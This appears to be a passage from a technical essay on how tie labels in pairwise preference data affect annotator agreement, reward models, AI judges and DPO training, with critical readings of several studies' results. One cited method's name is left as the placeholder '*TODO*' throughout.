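This is reasonable evidence that taste could explain most of the splits, but weaker evidence that it did. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58), and they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. None of the ten categories covers careless or random answers. Two replies also nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a cause will usually find one. If the researchers had also classified some pairs on which all the annotators agreed, they could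 have measured how often the same differences occur without a split.

### Whether divided pairs are close pairs

If annotators disagreed mostly about pairs that are close in quality, a small gap between two reward scores should indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this for another purpose. They trained reward models on each dataset and used the size of the score gap to look for pairs with strongly diverging preferences among 500 test pairs.

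AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random divided pair as more divided than a random pair from the rest. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Small reward gaps from Bradley-Terry models identified divided pairs in MultiPref with an AUROC of 0.458 when the models were trained on one combined label per pair, and 0.438 when they were trained on every annotator's label. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 0.482 and 0.489. Small gaps from two large public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

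The fifth premise predicts values clearly above 0.5, but all six are below 0.5. If 11% of the MultiPref test pairs are strongly divided, as in the full dataset, there are only about 55 of them and the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so most of these results are indistinguishable from chance. The exception is NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, at 0.400. Its gaps tended to be larger on the divided pairs than on the rest, which makes sense if people split strongly over replies that differ a lot.

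Reward scores are an imperfect measure of how close two replies are. When annotators agreed on which reply was better, the MultiPref model trained on combined labels gave its preferred reply a 79% chance of winning on average. When most annotators had called a tie, the average was 66%. The scores therefore reflect ties at least somewhat, but they don't identify the pairs that annotators disagreed about.

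Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs into three groups by how far apart the two models were in quality. The majority labels of experts and crowd workers differed on 48.1% of pairs from closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group and 51.4% for the models furthest apart. How high these figures are depends on how Jha breaks a tie between two annotators, but under premise five they should fall as the quality gap widens, and they do not. The test is rough, since a strong and a weak model can still give nearly identical replies to an easy question.

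### What reward models and AI judges do with a divided pair

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models and an AI judge that could name a winner or call a tie treat a pair that divided annotators more like an agreed preference or an agreed tie. The first column below is for a reward model trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores.

| Pairs | Gap between predicted scores, HelpSteer2 | AI judge names a winner, MultiPref | AI judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
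|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

In MultiPref, the AI judge named a winner as often on diverging pairs as on pairs with an agreed preference, and much less often on agreed ties. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward models in similar terms, but the figures in the first column are less extreme. The reward models' gap on diverging pairs is about halfway between the gaps for agreed ties and agreed preferences, and on strongly diverging pairs it is two thirds of the way from the tie figure to the preference figure. The AI judge's results on HelpSteer2 are also mixed, since its rate of naming a winner on diverging pairs as a whole is closer to its rate on agreed ties.

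A large gap between two replies' scores isn't always a mistake. If three annotators prefer one reply and a fourth prefers the other, the pair counts as diverging, and a Bradley-Terry model that gives the majority's choice a 75% chance of winning describes it correctly. But the same 75% could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers that reply and sometimes chooses the other by mistake, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the probability alone.

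### Reward models with a mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that output two numbers for each reply, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean is how good the reply is on average, and the standard deviation is how much people's opinions of it vary. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

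The correlation ρ accounts for annotators judging similar replies alike. Someone who hates refusals will dislike two nearly identical refusals equally, so annotators can disagree about how good each reply is without any of them preferring one to the other. Zhang and colleagues use ρ only during training, when they set it to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

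As in the threshold models, a tie is a difference within an interval around zero, here from −0.5 to 0.5. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training makes the predicted shares of these answers match the annotators' actual answers as closely as possible.

The Canberra and necklace pairs show what the second number adds. Both have a mean difference of zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25 for the first pair and 3 for the second, the model predicts these answers:

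| | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra pair | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Necklace pair | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The necklace prediction includes some ties and slight preferences, though the four annotators gave none, because a normal distribution has a single peak and can't represent two opposed groups with nobody in between. The distribution's spread also combines disagreement between annotators with each annotator's own inconsistency.

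Zhang and colleagues looked for divided pairs by comparing the gap between the means with the two standard deviations. The table shows each method's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices and its AUROC for finding divided pairs.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
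| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on all answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model gained 0.16 in AUROC on MultiPref without losing accuracy. The version in the second row, which does not use ties or strengths of preference, does worse on every measure. But it also leaves out the correlation between replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the tie labels.

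The improvement is real but small in practice. If 11% of pairs are strongly divided and the model's scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.615 means a developer who wants to catch half of the divided pairs must also flag about a third of the others. Only about 15% of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with 11% in a random sample. Part of the gain comes from a weak starting point. Reversing the test for the Nemotron model, so that large gaps are treated as the sign of division, would raise its AUROC from 0.400 to 0.600.

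Flagging can work better for the prompts with the most predicted disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the model in the last row to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that an AI judge scores, by how much people would probably disagree about the replies. They read the 50 ranked most divisive. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favored the reply that complied. In eight, the prompt was unclear. In six of those eight, one model asked the user for clarification, and it lost five times.

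### Marking every reasonable answer

Another way to separate the two pairs is to let each rater give more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls all the answers a rater finds reasonable a response set. For example, a rater judging whether a reply is toxic might accept both "yes" and "no" because the instructions don't define "toxic".

Suppose 100 people compare two replies, A and B, under forced choice, and 50 pick each. This split could mean that 50 people would accept only A and the other 50 only B, or that all 100 would accept either reply and picked one arbitrarily. Asking people to mark every reply they would accept would distinguish these cases, because each reply would get 50 marks in the first case and 100 in the second.

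The paper proves a general version of this. Raters' response sets can be recovered from their single answers if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it includes an option that raters are told to choose exactly when they find several answers reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of response sets fit the same single answers. For pairwise comparison, the paper recommends adding a clearly defined "tie" option.

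This is a good argument for a tie option, and it fits the four-annotator example. If the annotators of the Canberra pair had to guess, they would split two against two 37.5% of the time and appear to disagree. A tie option prevents that by keeping undecided annotators out of the votes for A and B, but actual disagreement still shows up only in those votes. To see it, a developer needs several annotators per pair, and they need to follow the definition of a tie, which people in earlier experiments often didn't.

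Developers usually choose the AI judge whose answers most often match people's single answers. The paper's experiments tested this practice on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent, with eight commercial language models as judges. Each model rated every item ten times in each format. The models differed widely in how they handled items with more than one reasonable answer. On fluency, the estimated chance that a model that had picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

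When an item has several acceptable answers, people and models may choose among them differently, so a model can match people's single answers and still misjudge which answers they find acceptable. Judges chosen by single answers performed up to 31% worse on practical tasks such as content filtering than judges chosen by response sets, which include every answer a person finds acceptable. In one fluency comparison, a standard agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts. Collecting both single answers and response sets for only 100 items worked almost as well as knowing exactly how people turn response sets into single answers.

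These results rely on simulated human responses. The datasets recorded only the single answer each person chose, so the experiments assumed various rates at which people would have accepted a second answer, within the range observed for the models. The 31% figure therefore shows what could go wrong, but the size of the effect with real annotators is unknown. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* also acknowledges that marking every reasonable answer may take annotators more effort.

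### AI judges on questions without consensus

When human annotators come from a divided population, their labels split if there are enough of them. If an AI judge replaces them all, that split can disappear, and the judge can avoid taking a side only by choosing a tie.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models use the tie option. They collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Where they had enough human answers, they kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, first answered the questions directly and could say that an issue was debatable. Each model then wrote a short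 defense of each side, and another copy of the same model compared the two defenses and could declare a tie.

The models often gave neutral answers when asked directly, but were much less neutral as judges in pairwise comparisons, where every model called ties less often on average. In moral dilemmas they tended to favor saving more lives, and on disputed scientific questions with mixed evidence they tended toward "no". On the questions with known human answers, the more consistently a judge took one side, the less its verdicts resembled the spread of those answers.

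Part of this may be an effect of the task. The judges had to compare helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and one of two essays on live music may be better written, so a judge could name it the winner without taking its side. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges that scored each text separately often gave equal scores when both sides were well argued, which suggests that they were rating the writing. But in a related test in which models debated each other, they found that the rate of ties depended mostly on the judging model and hardly at all on the models that wrote the arguments.

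AI judges don't always ignore disagreement. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and dissents, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as a third option. The models were less certain when the annotators agreed less. However, if all three annotators gave different answers, one must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say", so the models may have been responding to whatever makes a question hard for one person rather than to disagreement between people.

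When an AI judge prefers one response, it may agree more with one group of people than another. Jha had three open-weight models judge MultiPref pairs in both orders. On pairs where a model's verdict didn't depend on the order, all three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal AI judge would call a tie whenever people are likely to disagree. That would stop a benchmark from penalizing a model that asks for clarification when half of users would want it to. But the judge would then give the Canberra pair and the necklace pair the same label. A developer who wants to give some users long answers and others short ones needs to distinguish the two pairs. For that, the judge would have to report the predicted share of people who prefer each reply and the predicted share who are indifferent.

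## What happens when models are trained on ties

A tie option could be worth offering even if annotators disagree about when to use it, as long as the labels produce better models. Several studies since 2024 report that they do, most of them using language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Scores in DPO

DPO takes its scores from the language model itself. A reply has a high score if training has made the model more likely to produce it than it was at the start. For replies A and B, the score difference is

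d = β log(p_A / q_A) − β log(p_B / q_B)

where p_A and p_B are the model's current probabilities of producing the two replies, q_A and q_B are the starting model's probabilities, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. A larger β usually keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO puts d into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits it to the labels in the same way as a reward model.

Before training, d is zero for every pair, and it stays at zero as long as the ratio between the probabilities of A and B doesn't change. If the starting model is three times as likely to produce A as B, a model that has learned the tie perfectly is still three times as likely to produce A.

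### Three ways to treat a tied pair

Developers usually keep ties out of the training data, as Meta did with Llama 3. According to Chen and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen2 using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses, a method that rarely selects close pairs. Developers who want to keep ties can give them a target of 0.5 (the half-vote) or use a model in which a tie has its own probability.

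The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the score difference between replies A and B. A positive number means the label pushes it in A's favor. The last two rows use the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, set so that replies with equal scores tie half the time.

| Label | d is 0 | d is 1 | d is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| B wins | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.98 |
| Tie, dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
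| Tie, half-vote | 0 | −0.23 | −0.48 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper | 0 | −0.37 | −0.94 |
| Tie, Davidson | 0 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each response produces a gradient equal to the average of the gradients for a win by A and a win by B. Picking the winner of each tie at random therefore produces the same gradient on average, but with more noise.

A dropped tie does not itself change d, but d can still drift away from zero because training on other pairs also changes the model's probabilities for the two tied replies. Chen and colleagues measured this on tied translations held out of training. The score differences on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 in a model trained without ties and 1.3 in a model trained on ties with the Rao-Kupper loss. A difference of 13.2 gives one translation a better than 99.99% chance of winning.

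### How guessing shrinks a preference

Liu and colleagues worked out how estimated preferences change when annotators have no tie option and guess on close pairs. Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with a tie parameter ν of 3, and reply A scores 1 higher than reply B. With a tie option, they pick A 47.5% of the time, B 10.9% of the time and "tie" 41.5% of the time. Without it, the ties split evenly between the two replies, so A gets 68.3% and B 31.7%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels estimates the difference in scores as log(68.3 / 31.7), or about 0.77, instead of 1.

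The general result follows from the fact that an even split of the ties leaves A's lead over B, in percentage points, unchanged. If D is the true difference and D̂ the estimate, then

1 / (1 + e^(−D̂)) − 1 / (1 + e^(D̂)) = P(A wins) − P(B wins)

where the probabilities on the right come from the Rao-Kupper model. Solving for D̂ gives

D̂ = D + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−D)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−D))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to D, so the estimate is too close to zero. With ν = 3, very small differences shrink by a quarter, while a difference of 5 shrinks by only a tenth, to 4.5. This bias is fairly mild, because the order of the differences never changes and a developer can partly correct for the shrinkage by adjusting β.

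Half-votes produce exactly the same bias because they also split each tie evenly. The next table shows each treatment's estimate under each annotator model when the true difference is 1. As before, equal replies tie half the time.

| Treatment | Annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Annotators follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Half-vote or random winner | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Own probability, Rao-Kupper | 1.00 | 0.66 |
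| Own probability, Davidson | 1.54 | 1.00 |

Giving ties their own probability removes the bias only if the developer picks the right model of ties. With the wrong model, the error can be larger than when each tie counts as half a vote for each response.

The shrinkage also depends on guesses being random. If people follow their faint impression instead, as in the threshold account, 62% of the would-be ties in this example go to A, and the Bradley-Terry estimate is exactly 1. If ties leaned toward A as strongly as Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence answers leaned toward the correct one, the estimate would be 1.1, slightly too high.

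One result from Chen and colleagues is more consistent with random guessing by annotators. From a dataset in which people had chosen between two summaries of the same text, they selected the pairs that a trained model scored as closest. They then swapped the winner and loser in these pairs and trained again. The new model's summaries beat human-written ones 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the model trained on the original labels. The original choices in these pairs therefore carried little usable information. However, each figure comes from only 256 summaries, which is too few to detect a modest lean in those choices. Selecting pairs by the closeness of a model's scores also favors pairs whose labels the model couldn't predict.

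Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has no ties, by adjusting the DPO loss. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the adjusted loss and compared it with the same model trained with ordinary DPO. When the judge picked a winner, the adjusted version won 55.8% of the time with one AI judge and 53.7% with another. The adjustment acts like a margin in the loss, and a margin can help for other reasons, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic's annotators guessed at random.

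### Tied pairs in translation and summarization

Chen and colleagues tested DPO with and without ties on two translation tasks and on summarization. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they trained a model with DPO and took the pair with the smallest score difference for each text. Ties made up half of the translation data and about 15% of the summarization data.

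In the ordinary DPO runs that included ties, each tied pair still had a winner, which for translations was the one with the slightly higher BLEURT score. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions treated the same pairs as ties. The table gives each method's best result across the values of β tested. KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

| Method | BLEURT, Chinese-English | KL divergence | Summaries that beat human ones | KL divergence |
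|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, ties dropped | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

(The table leaves out a DPO model that scored 67.7 by writing translations three times as long as the reference.)

In translation, adding ties with an assigned winner lowered ordinary DPO's score by about half a point, while the other two versions lost no points and stayed much closer to the starting model. Most differences between the summarization win rates are within the margin of error, which is about six points either way. The lower KL divergence is easier to explain, because a tie holds the ratio between two replies' probabilities at its starting value, and half of the translation pairs were ties.

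The Davidson version is less different from a half-vote than it looks. When equal replies tie half the time, its formulas become

P(A wins) = s²

P(B wins) = (1 − s)²

P(tie) = 2s(1 − s)

where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/2)). These are the probabilities of two independent Bradley-Terry contests with half the score difference, where a tie means one win each. Training with this loss is the same as training ordinary DPO with half-votes and half the β, except that the loss is twice as large, which matters little with the optimizer they used.

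We can therefore use their results to compare half-votes with arbitrary winners by matching each Davidson run with the DPO run that had half its β. The half-vote version scores higher in all five matches for Chinese-English translation, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and in all three for summarization, by 1, 8 and 9 percentage points. This suggests that ties hurt ordinary DPO because each one was given an arbitrary winner, not because the Bradley-Terry model has no third outcome. A developer with tie labels may get most of the benefit from half-votes.

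These experiments probably overstate how well training on ties works. Out of 496 possible translation pairs for each sentence, the clear pairs were those furthest apart in BLEURT score and the tied pairs were the closest, so the data had almost nothing in between. Human annotators have to judge the pairs in between, where their thresholds matter most. The experiments also used BLEURT to measure the results. In French-English translation, one Rao-Kupper model scored 76.3 on BLEURT, almost the same as the 76.5 for DPO without ties at the same β. But its translations were 1.5 times as long as the reference, and on BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases, it scored 26.1 against DPO's 38.6.

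The final version of the paper, from 2025, adds results on mathematical reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that their two variants outperform DPO in both translation and mathematical reasoning.

### Gains without any ties

*TODO* applies the Rao-Kupper model to DPO in nearly the same way. It trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0% to 30% were ties. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 had given both answers the same score. Another GPT-4 model then graded the trained models' MT-Bench answers out of 10.

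| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, *TODO* | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, *TODO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

The new method beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but Mistral's largest gain came from data with no ties. Without ties, the method only adds a fixed margin of 0.5 to the loss, much as Meta added margins for *Llama 2*. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, but more ties made Mistral worse under both methods, perhaps because the total number of pairs was fixed, so each tie replaced a pair that had a winner.

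The results also vary in ways that ties can't easily explain. On six other benchmarks, Mistral's average score under ordinary DPO rose from 66.2% to 70.6% when 10% of the pairs were ties, then fell to 65.6% when 30% were. A few more training runs with different random seeds would show how much of this variation is noise.

*TODO* also tests ties that people declared. It compares Mistral models trained on Chatbot Arena votes with either no ties or 17% ties, measuring how often each model ranked new pairs the way visitors had. The threshold in the table is the log of the tie parameter ν.

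| Method | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| *TODO*, threshold 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| *TODO*, threshold 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| *TODO*, threshold 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| *TODO*, threshold 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's comparison with other methods uses a threshold of 0.1, at which ties raise accuracy by 1.7 points. At 0.5, the gain is 0.3 points, and at 0.8 ties reduce accuracy. If the test set has 1,500 pairs, like the one for UltraFeedback, each figure has a margin of error of about two points. These results are weak evidence that visitors' ties help, though the ties clearly did no great harm.

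Training failed on three of the four datasets with a threshold of 1.2, although Chen and colleagues used 1.1 without trouble. The difference in β may explain this. *TODO* sets β to 0.01, so a score difference of 1.2 requires the ratio between two replies' probabilities to change by a factor of e¹²⁰. With a β of 0.5, the factor is about 11. A threshold that works in one training setup may be far too wide in another.

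### Two AI judges, two sets of ties

Liu and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label ties in HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 response pairs. They asked both models whether the two responses in a pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties, and Qwen labeled 3,553.

They then trained Pythia-2.8B on sets with different shares of ties, using ordinary DPO and a Rao-Kupper version. The Rao-Kupper version did better as the share of ties grew, and it won clearly when every pair was a tie. They take this as evidence that ties improve the model, but the win on all ties shows only that ordinary DPO made the model worse by training it to prefer one of two similar replies. The Rao-Kupper version should have left the model unchanged in that case, because DPO normally starts with every score difference at zero, where a tie produces no gradient under Rao-Kupper.

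The source of the ties also seemed to matter. With Llama's ties, the Rao-Kupper version won more than half of the decided comparisons whenever ties made up over 20% of the data. With Qwen's ties, it did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have labeled ties less strictly. But they also swapped the judges that evaluated the results, so we can't tell whether the ties or the evaluation caused the difference.

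### Both good and both bad

A tie in these methods affects only the difference between two scores. If both replies give the wrong year for the moon landing, training on the tie doesn't make either of them less likely. *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) addresses this by sorting ties into "both good" and "both bad", so a developer can train the model toward two good replies or away from two bad ones.

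*When Labelers Stay Silent* reports that models trained on labels from small AI judges that could call ties were better than models trained on forced choices from larger AI judges or human experts. It concludes that letting labelers admit they can't tell two replies apart matters more than making them more capable. If so, good labels would be much cheaper. But the comparison changes both the labeler and the options, and the sorting adds information about absolute quality that a forced choice doesn't contain. To measure the value of the tie option alone, the same human experts would have to label the pairs with and without it.

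### Ties that developers construct

Ties can also teach a model which features of a reply to ignore. Preference data often contain features, such as length, that correlate with quality without being part of it, and a model may learn to prefer them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called tie training. A developer collects pairs of replies that are equally good but differ in other ways, picks the winner of each pair at random, and adds the pairs to the data for ordinary DPO.

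The random winners work because the loss corrects a wrong prediction more strongly than it reinforces a right one. Suppose a model favors longer replies and scores the longer reply in a tied pair 2 higher than the shorter one. If the random label picks the longer reply, the loss pushes the score difference up by 0.12. If it picks the shorter one, the loss pushes the difference down by 0.88, so the preference for length shrinks over many pairs.

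*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the work, describes an experiment in which a small Llama model recommended hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention center determined the right answer. In the training data, irrelevant features such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with hotel quality. The researchers then tested the model on data where this correlation was absent or reversed.

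| Training data | Match as in training | No match | Match reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus 30% ties with similar irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus 30% ties with very different irrelevant features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

This may be consistent with the finding that ties with a winner hurt ordinary DPO, because Chen and colleagues measured performance on the task that the model was trained for, and the hotel model didn't improve on its training task either. It improved only when the irrelevant features stopped matching quality. The hotel model also had more data, because the ties were added to the full set of winners, but ties with very different irrelevant features helped more than the same number of other ties.

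In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that some ties are much more useful than others. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both replies equally, so they select ties with large score differences. In their experiments, training on these ties reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features as much as training on a larger number of randomly chosen ties. By this reasoning, the two nearly identical Canberra replies would teach a model almost nothing.

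The work offers a good argument for a tie option. When annotators have to choose between two equally good replies, they may lean toward the longer one instead of guessing at random, and the model then learns to prefer length. The summary similarly warns that irrelevant features are especially likely to sway judgments between replies of nearly equal quality. A tie label avoids this if the annotator notices that the replies are equally good, but an annotator who is swayed by length may still pick the longer reply.

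It also matters whether the features that differ between tied responses are irrelevant. If a developer treats the necklace pair as a tie, training teaches the model to ignore length, even though all four annotators care about it.

### Who declared the ties

| Study | Source of the ties |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation | Closest BLEURT scores |
| Chen and colleagues, summarization | Smallest score difference in a model trained with DPO |
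| Liu and colleagues | Two AI judges |
| *TODO*, main experiments | Equal scores from GPT-4 |
| *TODO*, Chatbot Arena | Visitors |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | Small AI judges |
| Hotel experiment | Pairs constructed to be about equally good |

These studies support the claim that treating close pairs as ties during training helps, or at least does less harm than giving them an arbitrary winner. None of them tests whether human ties are consistent. The Arena experiment is the only one listed that uses ties from people, and it doesn't compare several visitors' answers to the same pair. Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both name the lack of human ties as a limitation.

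Better training results would not show whether annotators use ties consistently, because even inconsistent ties can be useful for training. In the earlier example, the two annotators with different thresholds hardly agreed beyond chance, but a model with a single threshold still estimated the score difference almost correctly. Training can also gain nothing from perfectly consistent ties if the model already scores the tied replies equally.

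A developer could test this directly by training separate models on different people's ties for the same pairs. With MultiPref, for example, the developer could train one model on the crowd workers' labels and another on the experts', then check whether the two models treat the same new pairs as close.
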